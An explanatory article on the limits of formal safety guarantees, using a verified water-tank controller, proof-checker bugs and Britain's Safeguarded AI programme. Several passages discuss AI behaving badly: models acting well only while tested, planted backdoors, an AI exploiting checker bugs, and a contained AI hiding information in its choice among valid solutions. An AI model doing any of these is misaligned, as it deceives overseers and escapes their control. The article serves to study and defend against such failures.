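# False assurance from claims that AI is provably or guaranteed safe

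## What a formal guarantee says and what it leaves open

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system, such as a program, a chip or a controller for a physical device, has a stated property. A successful proof gives a formal guarantee that, under a set of assumptions, the property holds in every case allowed by a given description of the system's surroundings. Engineers have produced such proofs for models of train control, air traffic management and robotic surgery. Some researchers want to do the same for advanced AI and call the systems they hope to build "provably safe" or "guaranteed safe".

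A formal guarantee can be valid and still leave people thinking a system is safer than it is, because the proof is about a model that may not match the world in which the system is used. If the words "provably safe" persuade someone to deploy the system or drop another safeguard, people can be harmed even if the mathematics is correct.

### A tank that never overflows

Mitsch, Passmore and Platzer (2014), in *Collaborative Verification-Driven Engineering of Hybrid Systems*, use a classical example: a water tank with a controller that sets the flow in or out once per time interval. Call the water level x, the height of the rim L and the length of the interval τ. Let f be the flow, measured as the rise in level per second. The controller may choose any flow that passes one test:

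f ≤ (L − x)/τ

Suppose the rim is at 10 metres, the water stands at 9.4 metres and the controller acts once a minute. That leaves 0.6 metres, so the level may rise by at most 0.6/60 = 0.01 metres per second.

To prove that the tank never overflows, suppose the level x is at or below the rim L when an interval begins. After t seconds the level is x + f·t, and t is never more than τ. If f is zero or negative, the level does not rise. If f is positive, then x + f·t ≤ x + f·τ ≤ x + (L − x) = L. The level is therefore still at or below the rim when the next interval begins, and the same argument applies again, however long the tank runs and whichever permitted flows the controller picks.

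Mitsch and Platzer (2018), in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, write guarantees like this one in the form "assumptions → [system] safety", meaning that if the assumptions hold at the start, every run of the system stays safe. A full statement of a guarantee has five parts: system S has property P in model M under assumptions A, as checked by trusted base T. For the tank, S is the controller with its test, and P is "the level never passes L". M is the rule that the level rises by exactly f each second and that the controller always acts on time. A includes the starting condition that the tank is not already overflowing. T is everything unproved that must be right for the proof to count. For a proof this short, T is a careful reader; for a long one, it is a proof-checking program and the computer that runs it.

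### How each part can fail

A proof can establish the wrong property. The specification is the exact statement that a proof establishes, and the specification gap is the difference between that statement and what people wanted. For example, a controller that keeps a tank's inlet shut forever satisfies the specification that the tank must never overflow, and so does one that drains the tank completely. If the tank feeds a sprinkler system, the danger is an empty tank, which a proof about overflow doesn't rule out.

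A specification can also contain a mistake. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs' Verified Code* (2026) examines libcrux, an encryption library that CE Labs makes and had partly verified. One formula in the specification had the wrong rounding constant. In the smallest case, it turned an input of 0 into 832, where the official standard requires 0. (For 11-bit values, the specification and the standard agree on more than two thirds of inputs, although the post says they disagree on every input.) The running code had the right constant. If a programmer had changed the running code to match the specification, the code would have provably met the specification but violated the standard.

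The model can be wrong too. In the tank model the valve delivers exactly the flow that the controller orders, and nothing else adds water. A real valve may pass a little more, and it may rain. This difference between the world model and the world is the model gap. Mitsch and Platzer regard it as inevitable, since any model of physics deviates from reality, and their remedy is to build the error into the model. Applied to the tank, let the true flow exceed the ordered flow by up to δ, and let the true level exceed the gauge reading r by up to Δ. The derivation above then gives a stricter test:

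f ≤ (L − r − Δ)/τ − δ

With a possible error of 10 centimetres in the reading and 1 millimetre per second in the flow, the permitted rise in the example drops from 10 millimetres per second to about 7.3. The new model is a sound overapproximation, meaning it allows for everything the real tank can do, and possibly more, so anything safe in the model is also safe in the real tank. This guarantee depends on the true errors staying within Δ and δ, and somebody has to get those two numbers from real gauges and valves.

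Other assumptions go unstated because nobody recognized them as assumptions. The first version of the proof assumed that the controller had access to the actual level x, but a controller has only a gauge reading. If the gauge sticks at 6 metres, the original test keeps allowing a rise of almost 7 centimetres a second, and the tank overflows even though the controller follows its verified rule.

The December 2005 accident at the Buncefield oil depot in England shows how a level gauge fails, although it did not involve formal proof. Competent Authority Strategic Management Group's *Buncefield* describes two forms of level control on the tank, a gauge that employees used to monitor filling and an independent switch meant to stop filling automatically at a high level. According to Process Engineering's *Buncefield blast linked to faulty controls*, the gauge reading stopped changing at around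 3 a.m. while petrol kept arriving at 550 cubic metres an hour. The tank should have been full by 5.20, and by then it had received nearly 1,300 cubic metres that the gauge did not show. The Independent reported that the independent alarm also appeared to have been broken. Petrol overflowed, the vapour spread, and the depot exploded.

Mitsch and Platzer address this with run-time monitors, which observe the system in use and react when observations depart from the model. The monitors compare successive measurements with what the model permits, because detecting the overflow itself would be too late to prevent it. A measured level that stays constant while fuel flows in contradicts the model within a few readings, which would have given about two hours of warning at Buncefield. Such a monitor needs its own proof of correctness, or it may miss the deviation that matters. When a deviation is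 detected through its physical effects, the fallback can only start after the deviation has begun.

A formal guarantee also depends on its trusted base, which includes the software that checks the proof. In Lean, a programming language and proof assistant, people write proofs that a small core program, the kernel, checks. The Lean (2026) release note of 28 July describes a bug that let a malicious program make the kernel accept a proof of "False", or of any other theorem. Any statement follows from a contradiction, so the same bug would make it possible to "prove" that a tank with its inlet jammed open never overflows. The bug came to light after Ramana Kumar published a supposed disproof, produced with AI assistance, of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known problem about whole numbers. In their own account, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the developers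 say they pushed a fix one hour after the report. Six days earlier, another Lean (2026) release had fixed a different kernel bug, which Patrick Hulin found with the help of the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol.

The standard defence, which Lean (2026) set out in June, is to have several people write kernels independently, since a disagreement between two kernels exposes bugs that neither would catch alone. This is a good defence, but Kumar demonstrated that one proof could exploit both the kernel bug and an unrelated bug in an independent checker. Both July bugs required a program built to cheat, so they posed little risk to a mathematician working honestly. Such bugs are a greater concern when an AI system searches for anything the checker will accept.

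### The risk that remains

Suppose a proof bounds the chance of harm at ε. Somebody who has to decide whether to switch the system on needs a different number, because ε applies only if the assumptions hold. Let q be the chance that they fail, and let h be the chance of harm if they do. "Assumptions" has to mean everything here: that the property captures the harm people care about, that the model is adequate, that the gauge reads true, that the checker is sound. With chance 1 − q all of that holds, and the chance of harm is at most ε. With chance q something fails, and the chance of harm is h. Adding the two branches gives the bound that the decision-maker actually faces:

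(1 − q)·ε + q·h

Suppose a proof shows that the chance of harm is at most one in a million if its assumptions hold. If there is a 1% chance that some assumption fails, and a 10% chance of harm when one does, the overall chance of harm is at most 0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.00100099. This is about one in a thousand, or about a thousand times the stated bound.

Nearly all of the total comes from the second term. A stronger proof that cut ε to one in a billion would lower the total by less than a tenth of one per cent, while halving q would halve it. Even if ε were zero, a risk of one in a thousand would remain. For the stated bound to be roughly right, q·h would have to be no larger than ε. With h at 10%, the chance that any assumption fails could then be at most one in 100,000. The decision-maker would need to be 99.999% confident that the assumptions about the gauge, the valve, the specification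 and everything else all hold.

The formula comes from *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008), which applies it to scientific reports about catastrophes. In its example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If the report's argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening if it is, the overall chance is just over one in a million. The paper also gives evidence of how often careful work goes wrong. It reports that between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers would be retracted if they all received the scrutiny that top journals do, and that hospitals get roughly 1–2% of drug doses wrong. Neither figure transfers to engineering proofs, and q for a novel system is a matter of judgement, though it would be remarkable to claim a value as low as one in 100,000.

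Ord and colleagues say a sound argument needs an adequate theory, an adequate model and a correct calculation. Machine-checked proof makes mistakes in the calculation very unlikely, despite Lean's problems in July, but it does little to ensure that the theory and the model are adequate.

When ε is tiny, almost any value of h is larger, so doubt about the argument raises the estimate of risk. For middling probabilities, Ord and colleagues accept that a failed assumption might just as well make a system safer than the proof suggests. A second, independent argument for safety reduces the chance that every argument is flawed. Building a wall around the tank lowers h, while removing a monitor because the tank now has a certificate raises it.

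### False assurance

Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, define false assurance as "unjustified confidence that safety goals have been met". They argue for examining the beliefs of the people who make decisions about designs and operations, who often did not do the safety work. For guarantees, false assurance can be defined a little more precisely as more confidence in a system's safety than the evidence supports, when that confidence affects a decision. A manager who acts on a stated risk of one in a million when the evidence supports one in a thousand has false assurance, even if every line of the proof is correct.

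False assurance can come from a wrong proof, as might have happened with the Lean kernel bug. It can also come from a correct proof that somebody misreads, taking "never overflows in the model" to mean "never overflows". Buyers and managers who never saw the proof can be misled by the label "verified" because it doesn't include the proof's assumptions. Repairing the checker doesn't stop people from misreading a correct proof. A better explanation in the technical paper might, but it doesn't help buyers who saw only the label.

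The libcrux dispute has examples of all this in one library. Symbolic Software found a lemma, a step in a larger proof, which falsely states that certain 12-bit numbers, ranging from 0 to 4095, always fit into a single bit. The default build did not detect the error because it skipped checking modules marked as slow. The project's verification status table listed "yes" for the module's correctness, although a comment in the file gave its status as "Lax". *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026), from the same firm, counts thirteen vulnerabilities in CE Labs' libraries that escaped verification. Nine were in unverified code, and one caused real decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. A second paper, *Verification Facade* (Kobeissi, 2026), gives a name to verification that covers less than it appears to.

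Symbolic Software is a party to a bitter quarrel, so its account of CE Labs' motives deserves less weight than its code listings, which anyone can check. The claim about the code failed because of the wrong rounding constant and the false lemma, but Symbolic Software does not report that either made the running code misbehave. Bhargavan (2026) had already replied to the earlier findings for CE Labs in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*. He agrees with his critics that one should be precise about what a proof covers and resist simplifying it for a larger audience, and he writes that the company has begun to revise its documentation.

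### Proof, testing and frontier AI

Testing does not resolve these difficulties. A million trial runs of the tank cover a million combinations of levels and flows, while the short proof above covers every possible combination. The cases that tests miss can be the ones that matter. Ord and colleagues mention a search routine in the standard Java libraries that was in use for nine years before anyone found that it failed on very large lists. A proof about lists of every length has to account for the very large ones, provided that its model limits the size of numbers as the machine does.

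Tests, unlike proofs, involve the actual valve and the actual gauge. But using a test result to predict the next case requires assuming that the next case is similar, and that assumption is also a model, usually an unwritten one. Mitsch and Platzer make this point in defence of verification, arguing that giving up models would mean giving up all predictions. People can at least dispute, measure and monitor an assumption that is written into a proof. Rae and Alexander add that trying to construct a proof can itself expose ambiguous requirements and bugs.

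When a system uses machine learning, its model of the world becomes the hard part to verify. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, give the example of a self-driving car with a guard, a conventional program that checks each proposed action for safety. Engineers can verify the guard to a high standard, but it relies on a learned perception system's picture of the road, which nobody can verify to the same standard. If the perception system misses a pedestrian, the guard approves the manoeuvre. Bloomfield and Rushby also note that formal methods can handle small neural networks but not large ones, which have no formal specification anyway.

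Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) reach a similar judgement in *Singapore Consensus*, a statement of research priorities from a conference of more than 100 participants. They write that formal verification provides "a 100% guarantee given specified assumptions". They consider it useful for proving that AI-written code, the software around a model, or containment measures meet precise specifications. They concluded that the models and methods of 2025 did not permit strong assurance about the behaviour of frontier systems, the most capable general-purpose AI, but that further work might make it possible. They also distinguish verification ("did I build the system right?") from validation ("did I build the right system?"), and only validation addresses the specification gap.

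They list, among the things still missing, models that describe an AI system's effects on its environment well enough to support a proof. Better prediction alone will not produce such models. Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, observes that the world models AI systems now learn can forecast well but often don't include the operating limits, uncertainty bounds and assumptions on which a safety claim rests. Guaranteed Safe AI, a framework for giving advanced systems formal guarantees, needs world models that include them.

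## Guaranteed Safe AI and the British Safeguarded AI programme

Guaranteed Safe AI is a family of research proposals, some of them older than the name. The position paper *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) defined the family, and its seventeen authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. That year Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a publicly funded body, began a programme called Safeguarded AI to build such systems, directed by David Dalrymple. By May 2026 the programme had a new director and a different plan, and there was much less hope of the international agreement it had set out to bring about.

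### The three components

A Guaranteed Safe AI system has a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model predicts, in mathematical form, the results of each possible AI output. The specification defines which results are acceptable. The verifier establishes, relative to the world model, that the system meets the specification, or that its chance of failing to do so is below some bound.

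Without a world model, a proof can only relate a system's inputs to its outputs. For example, it might show that small changes to a picture never change the label an image classifier gives it. Whether an instruction to a power station hurts anybody depends on the rest of the grid, so a proof about harm needs a description of the grid.

Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA's first thesis for the programme, gives an example of a specification. It limits the chance that the AI harms someone who would have been unharmed if the AI had done nothing:

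P(someone is harmed with the AI, but would not be if it did nothing) < 1/10,000

The example also shows how much a specification can leave out. Suppose an AI replaces a competent grid operator and then does nothing. It meets this specification, because anyone hurt in the blackout would also have been hurt in the comparison case. Dalrymple plans separate requirements for doing the job well, which would exclude the idle AI, but somebody has to think of them. "Harmed" also needs a formal definition. If designers use a measurable stand-in for harm, a system that searches hard for ways to satisfy it may find some that still cause harm. Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that a more capable AI may need a more accurate specification.

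*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* ranks approaches to each component on a scale by how much safety they would give if they worked, so a high level may not be achievable.

| Component | Lowest level | An intermediate level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | No explicit model | Level 3: models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited | A specification that holds in every possible world, so that no model is necessary |
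| Specification (0–7) | None | Level 3: hand-written rules for limited properties | Everything that people might want, in all contexts |
| Verifier (0–10) | No quantitative guarantee | Level 4: automated search for inputs that make the system fail | A proof short enough for humans to read and check |

One system can mix levels, for example by modelling its own sensors more rigorously than the people around it. For a strong guarantee, Dalrymple and colleagues want a verifier at Level 8 or above. At Level 8 the verifier can stop after a finite time and report how much it has not covered. At Level 9 it gives an upper bound on the true chance of failure, relative to the world model.

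ARIA's plan combined the components in a workflow built around a gatekeeper, which lets an AI system act only after a checker has accepted a proof of safety. In Dalrymple's design, people and AI systems of roughly human ability write the world model and the specification together, and humans review every change. Engineers then train an AI that may be much more capable to do the task in a form suited to formal proof. Another AI searches for a proof that the chance of an unsafe outcome stays below a set limit in every situation the world model allows. If a small, formally verified checker accepts the proof, the system goes into use.

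Checking a proof is far easier than finding one. Dalrymple and colleagues say a checker can be written in a few hundred lines of code, so nobody needs to trust the AI that found the proof. People still need to trust the world model and the specification, because the checker cannot compare them with the world.

### Why testing was not enough

The case for this effort is that testing cannot rule out rare or deliberate failures. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, but users found ways around its safety measures within a day of release. Deliberate failures are even harder to find. Someone who tampers with an AI model can plant a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour set off by a secret trigger. Without the trigger, some backdoors are as hard to find as a cipher is to break. A system might also recognise that it is being tested and behave well until the test ends, which researchers call deceptive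 alignment.

Test results can also go out of date. Dalrymple and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a human stepping in. If other drivers get used to such cars and start to drive more aggressively around them, the old figure may no longer hold.

Dalrymple sets the two methods side by side. An evaluation takes a finite list of questions, call it Q, and estimates how often the model's answers are unsafe. The guarantee that he wants is about a family I of starting conditions, which can be infinite:

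for every C in I, P(unsafe outcome, starting from C) ≤ p

Unlike testing, the proof covers every starting condition in I, so a backdoor whose trigger can occur in I would have to show up in the attempt to prove the bound, however rare the trigger is. But the proof doesn't cover starting conditions outside I, and the people who choose I can forget something just as easily as the people who choose Q.

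Dalrymple and colleagues support their case with the history of bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade. This is good evidence that theory improves safety but weaker evidence for proof, since bridge engineers rely on calculation, generous margins and inspection. The paper also recommends a mixture, with evaluations and other less demanding methods in use while the ambitious ones are being developed.

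### What "guaranteed" covers

The paper's definition is broader than the name suggests. It accepts a formal proof, a sound upper bound on the chance of breaking the specification, or an "asymptotic guarantee", which can be an estimate that would become correct if the verifier ran for long enough.

Suppose one in ten million possible futures ends in disaster, and the verifier has sampled a million of them at random. There is a 90% chance that the sample contains no disasters and so gives no sign of the danger. The estimate will eventually become accurate with more sampling, but people have to decide using the one they have. A system with this assurance could still count as Guaranteed Safe, and the label doesn't show what level its verifier reached.

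Nora Ammann, a co-author of the paper who then worked as the technical specialist on ARIA's programme, responded to this and other criticisms in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). She grants that an asymptotic proof is weaker, because nobody can trust the estimate it gives at any given moment. She also denies that anyone is promising 100% safety. In her view, the critics offer a false choice between certainty and mere estimates, when a proof can establish, say, that a component has at most a 1% chance of overheating. Such a bound would be useful, but it is still a statement about a model, and the definition requires the model to overapproximate the AI's relevant effects only "if feasible".

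### Moving the problem into the model

Zac Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a tool that about a million developers use to test their programs, and says he is fond of formal verification. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he argues that its advocates in AI safety overstate what it can do.

One of his objections is that an AI model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, are far too many for verification tools to handle. Treating them as exact real numbers would simplify the mathematics, but computers round, and he considers conclusions that ignore the rounding irrelevant. Ammann largely agrees that the weights are intractable, but answers that the guarantees concern the formal world model, which might contain small neural networks but nothing the size of a frontier model. That is a good answer for a gatekeeper that checks each proposed action regardless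 of how the AI arrived at it, but it works less well for the first ARIA thesis, which also included a plan to turn a frontier model into a network that a proof would cover directly. Dalrymple hoped to compress the model until that became possible.

Hatfield-Dodds has a more general objection to the three-part design: "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". Someone still has to show that the world model matches the world. He would rather researchers spent the time on threat modelling, which means listing what could go wrong and asking why it would or wouldn't.

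Like Mitsch and Platzer, Ammann and her co-authors reply that every method relies on assumptions about the world, and that those that are written down can at least be challenged. They add that if nobody can model the world well enough to show that an AI meets a specification, presumably nobody can ensure by other means that it does. But people keep many things reasonably safe without a model good enough for a proof, by going slowly, keeping the stakes low and correcting mistakes.

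Moving a problem can still be worthwhile if the new problem is easier than the old one. The proof about the water tank in the previous section turned the question "will it overflow?" into questions about the errors of one gauge and one valve, which an engineer can measure. By 2026 Ammann had become director of the ARIA programme, and its second thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), describes the same kind of shift. As verification grows in scale, she writes, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which humans must audit carefully. She and Hatfield-Dodds agree that the difficulty moves to the specs and assumptions, but disagree on how far people, with AI to help them, can deal with it there.

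### Can anyone know that a model is sound?

Ammann's main technical reply is that a world model doesn't need to be exact, only a sound overapproximation, like the tank model that allowed for errors in the gauge and the valve. Her example is a model whose only claim about a temperature is that it will stay below 50. If that claim is true and the system is safe at every value below 50, the system is safe, even if nobody knows the actual temperature. Ammann also quotes a critic, Andrew Dickson, who had argued that guarantees would need detailed data about the initial state of the world. Her reply answers him too, because a model of this kind can use limits instead of exact values.

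The reasoning is valid. Let W be the set of courses that events can really take, and M the set that the model allows. If W lies inside M, and everything in M is safe, then everything in W is safe. The verifier proves that everything in M is safe, but somebody has to examine the world to find out whether W lies inside M.

Dalrymple and colleagues describe world models that come with a proof that they are sound abstractions of fundamental physical laws. Where those laws are well established, it is hard to imagine a better foundation for a model. But they note that physics alone won't show whether a molecule is poisonous, because that depends on facts about human cells that have to be learned from observation.

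Observation can refute a model and cannot prove it. One reading of 51 shows that the temperature model is unsound, while any number of readings below 50 leaves open what the next will be. Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for what follows. If a model has at most a chance ε of being wrong at each step, then a policy that is provably safe in the model for n steps will be safe in the world with a probability of at least

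(1 − ε)ⁿ

For a controller that acts once a second, with ε at one in a million, the formula gives a lower bound of 99.994% on the probability of safety over a minute. The bound falls to 91.7% over a day (86,400 seconds) and to practically zero over a year. The controller may do much better than this, since a wrong model doesn't always lead to harm, but the proof no longer gives any reason to expect it.

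To promise 99% over a year, ε would have to be about 3 in 10 billion. By a standard rule of statistics, N independent trials without an error support, at 95% confidence, an error rate of no more than about 3/N. If observation is the only evidence, showing that ε is low enough would take roughly 300 years without an error. A thousand identical installations could gather that much evidence in under four months, provided that they were identical and conditions didn't change. Dalrymple and colleagues looked for something better than testing because of these same provisos.

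Designers can also widen the model until they are confident that it covers what can really happen, but this makes the model less useful. For example, a grid model in which every household may switch on every appliance at once is almost certainly sound in that respect, but there may be no way to run the power stations that is safe in every case the model allows. If there isn't, the verifier rejects every plan until someone narrows the model by deciding which coincidences won't happen.

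The best way to handle an assumption is to make it true. If engineers fit a fuse that blows at 13 amps, they no longer have to predict that the current will stay below about 13 amps, though they do have to trust the fuse. This is why the framework looks strongest where engineers know or control the surroundings. Dalrymple and colleagues report that people have already written adequate models by hand for some controllers in aircraft and self-driving cars.

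In the discussion below Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds called it risible to claim that sound overapproximations could be both feasible and non-vacuous. That seems too harsh for a well-understood machine. But nobody in the discussion sketched how to build such an overapproximation for anything that involves human psychology, although another participant asked. Ammann illustrates useful abstraction with Google DeepMind's table-tennis robot, which trained in a simulation that represented the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs. The robot beats most humans, but as she notes, nobody has certified a limit on the simulation's error. It is therefore unknown whether this good approximation is also an overapproximation.

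### Backups, monitors and short horizons

Ammann's other replies concern what happens when the model fails, or when a long-term proof is too hard. One is the black-box simplex architecture, in which an advanced controller runs the system and a simple, conservative one stands by as a fallback. Before each action, the verifier shows that the simple controller could still rescue the system afterwards, so it doesn't have to show that the advanced controller is safe in general.

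In the water tank example, suppose the rim is at 10 metres and the backup can only close the inlet, during which the level can rise by another 0.3 metres. Every level up to 9.7 metres is then recoverable. The advanced controller may take any action that the verifier can show will leave the water at or below 9.7 metres. If the verifier can't show this, or runs out of time, the backup takes over at a level that the previous check has already shown to be recoverable. The same reasoning applies at every step, so a proof about the next few moments is enough to keep the tank safe indefinitely, even if the advanced controller is a neural network that nobody understands.

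This elegantly avoids the objection that proofs are feasible only for short periods, but it still depends on the 0.3 metres. If the inlet valve jams, the backup fails along with the controller it backs up. Dalrymple and colleagues want the backup to have its own world model with weaker assumptions, which would help, since weaker assumptions are more likely to be true. The backup also needs a safe state to put the system in. A car can usually pull over, but a system for planning the response to an epidemic, one of the applications ARIA considered, has no equivalent.

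Ammann also defends guarantees that expire. The AI may act for a limited time and then needs a new proof, or else the system shuts down or switches to a safe mode. Each proof is easier, and new measurements can correct the model between proofs. But if the chance of error per second stays the same, dividing a day into 1,440 separately verified minutes doesn't change the figure for the whole day, which was 91.7% in the example above. Shorter periods therefore reduce the risk only to the extent that the new measurements reduce it.

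Ammann and Dalrymple both also want run-time monitors. Hatfield-Dodds thinks monitoring is an excellent idea, but said in the discussion that it would be pointless for anyone who believed they had a guarantee. The reasoning is unfair, because the guarantee is conditional and a monitor checks whether the condition still holds. But the objection is harder to answer as a criticism of the word "guaranteed", which leaves the condition out.

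### Closed domains and dangerous systems

Hatfield-Dodds's sharpest complaint is that the agenda's advocates argue it is feasible by discussing closed, well-understood domains, which exclude natural language, but argue it is important by saying that current and near-future AI needs rigorous guarantees. He acknowledges that the two arguments often come from different advocates.

Ammann limits the method quite strictly. She says it suits domains that have a solid scientific basis and no dominant chaotic dynamics, such as electricity grids and supply chains, and is less suited to problems that depend on the actions of individual people. She also doesn't consider it a promising way to build safe chatbots, because natural language is so open-ended that specifying safety formally seems intractable. This is a large concession, since most people encounter advanced AI through chatbots.

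The AI she wants to make safe is nevertheless very capable. It might be able to exploit human psychology, copy itself out of its developer's computers or do research on its own. Her answer to the apparent contradiction is containment. People would not talk to such an AI. They would give it narrow technical tasks, and only solutions with a valid proof would leave the box. Many narrow applications could together cover a good deal of ground, and some would protect the infrastructure that a rogue AI might attack. (The most disputed of her examples, screening DNA orders for danger, belongs to the next section.)

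One participant asked for an estimate of the share of economically valuable work that guarantees would cover. The first ARIA thesis gives a related figure. Dalrymple assumed that, if the programme succeeded, AI behind guarantees would for ten years earn 16.9% of what unconstrained AI could. If that is about right, developers would have to forgo more than four fifths of their potential earnings for a decade.

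A contained AI might also hide something in a solution that passes every check. Ammann would require a proof that the solution is the only correct one. The AI could then only give the answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit of information. Where that is too strict, she would limit how much information the choice of solution can carry. Practical problems often have many acceptable solutions. If a grid controller picks one of 1,024 equally safe schedules every minute, each choice can carry ten bits, or 1,800 bytes a day, about a page of text. Another defender of the approach hoped that training the AI to prefer simple solutions would reduce the danger enough, and wanted an experiment to test this. A critic replied that a good result would mean only that nobody had yet found a way in which the system was unsafe, which is the kind of evidence that testing provides.

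Commenters on Ammann's post also discussed the name. One participant, who works on Guaranteed Safe AI, had presented it as a few slices of Swiss cheese. In this common safety engineering model, every layer of protection has holes, and safety comes from stacking layers whose holes don't line up. The participant wrote that if people agree with that picture, "guaranteed safe" is a misnomer, because nobody takes "guarantee" to mean protection with holes. Someone else replied that the model describes the whole collection of safety methods and need not describe Guaranteed Safe AI on its own. The first participant was unconvinced, and said that anything short of a cure-all is a slice with holes.

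Ammann had said at the outset that the method is no panacea, and the paper recommends defence in depth, so little disagreement remained about the substance. The critics are more persuasive about the name. Specialists will understand that the guarantee is relative to a world model, but a minister or a customer probably won't, and might conclude that one good layer of defence makes the others unnecessary.

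### ARIA's programme from 2024 to 2026

In the first thesis, Dalrymple hoped not only for a technical demonstration but for a global scientific consensus that there was a feasible way to use frontier AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees. That approach would have to make it safe to release the full power of AI in less than 15 years and bring in enough money along the way. Rival powers could then agree to follow it and have reasons to keep the agreement.

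He supported this with a simple game in which two players each choose safe or mainstream AI. The payoff is 1 for winning the race with a mainstream AI that behaves well and 0 for an accident. The table gives each player's expected payoff.

| | Rival chooses safe AI | Rival chooses mainstream AI |
|---|---|---|
| Player chooses safe AI | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| Player chooses mainstream AI | 0.51 | 0.28 |

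Both players choosing safe AI is stable, and so is both choosing mainstream AI, because a player who switches alone gets 0.51 instead of 0.66 in the first case and 0.08 instead of 0.28 in the second. The players therefore need a way to move together from mainstream AI to safe AI, which the consensus was meant to provide.

The numbers depend on an assumed accident risk of 0.6% for safe AI, which was not derived from a proof, and 50% for mainstream AI. Reworking the game with other values shows that the agreement stays stable until the risk from safe AI reaches about 24%. This partly helps Dalrymple's case, because guarantees could be far from perfect and still be worth agreeing on. But two powers could also keep the agreement, each accepting the 0.6% figure, while the true risk was thirty times as high.

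ARIA's public language was more confident than that of the technical papers. Its *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) describes the gatekeeper as "acting as a safety guarantee for the AI model or system". An early programme page promised the kind of guarantees that people expect of nuclear power and passenger aviation. Those industries also rely on regulators, inspections and long operating records.

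In 2025 ARIA invited bids, due by 1 October, for a single £18 million grant to carry out all the machine-learning research that the gatekeeper needed. It did not award the grant. In an interview published on 28 November, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that every frontier model of the past year had been more capable than he expected. A special team now seemed to him much less valuable, because ordinary commercial progress would soon supply many of the same abilities. He had told colleagues that he would more likely than not select nobody, and ARIA's chief technology officer asked why they didn't stop at once.

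The programme turned instead to mathematical tools that any AI could use, and Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall. He also argued that a trusted proof checker gives an AI in training feedback that is much harder to cheat than ordinary tests, since a proof has to cover all cases. This is true as long as the checker is sound, but such an AI could learn to exploit bugs like those that came to light in Lean's kernel eight months later.

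In January 2026 Dalrymple gave the Guardian a bleaker assessment. He said that the world might not have time to get ahead of the safety problem, and that nobody could assume advanced AI systems were reliable. According to Mint's report of the interview, he thought the science needed to establish reliability was "just not likely to materialise in time given the economic pressure", and that the next best thing was to control and mitigate the downsides. He was speaking about AI systems in general, and a gatekeeper is meant to control systems that can't be trusted. Still, he had designed Britain's programme for guaranteed safety, and he said this less than two years after the first thesis.

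Dalrymple then became an adviser and Ammann took over as director, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page. ARIA also dropped the planned second round of applications in physical systems, which was meant to demonstrate a gatekeeper outside software, but let existing projects finish. One of those teams had interviewed more than 80 people in pharmaceutical supply chains and built models of how those supply chains work. ARIA explains the change by saying that the programme had relied on the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, and that the pace of progress had falsified it. A gatekeeper protects people only from the AI behind it, so it does little good if a comparable AI is openly available.

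Ammann's thesis of May 2026 makes the programme's change of direction official. She writes that timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow "has become less likely", and that the £18 million has gone to tooling. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity and moving to energy, transport and medical devices once the tools have matured. Starting with software has a good precedent. In an American military research programme, formally verified components withstood sustained attack by expert testers on real systems, including a helicopter with people on board.

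One of her open questions is whether frontier models will remain "reasonably steerable through 2030". AI agents are supposed to help write the proofs and models without anyone having to trust the agents blindly, but she acknowledges that their usefulness depends on how reliable and aligned they are. Proof checking removes the need to trust an AI's proofs, but not the need to trust its help with the specification. Later sections discuss this problem in AI-written software.

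Since May, ARIA has moved from a single call for cybersecurity proposals to rolling applications. Its *Funding opportunities* page lists £20 million in total, including about £2.5–3.5 million for each of three to six "blue teams". These teams will build security-critical software whose main security properties have machine-checked proofs, and red teams will then attack it. The attacks could expose a wrong specification or a missing assumption, which a proof checker can't catch. According to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* notice, one round of applications closed on 31 October 2026. Hatfield-Dodds had called Guaranteed Safe AI vaporware and said he would love to see a demonstration project. A defender thought it unfair to say this less than a year after the paper appeared. The new projects could provide a demonstration for software, but the broader claim remains untested because the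 physical applications have been postponed.

### A policy without the guarantee

Suppose a government had read the first thesis in 2024, made gatekeepers the centre of its AI policy and let its testing capacity decline. By the middle of 2026, it would have had no working gatekeeper for powerful AI and little prospect of the agreement meant to make everybody use one. It would have had a growing set of tools for proving things about software. These are useful and make some attacks harder, but they don't limit what a newly released model does. The risk formula in the previous section is for proofs whose assumptions may fail, but this government would have had no proof at all when it had to make a decision.

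ARIA misled nobody by changing course. It published its reasons, including the assumption that had turned out false, and a research agency should be able to back an idea that may not work. Britain's policy also did not depend on the result. The country kept its AI Security Institute, which tests the most powerful models before release, and the government announced a further £120 million for it on 24 October 2026, according to *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* in The Straits Times.

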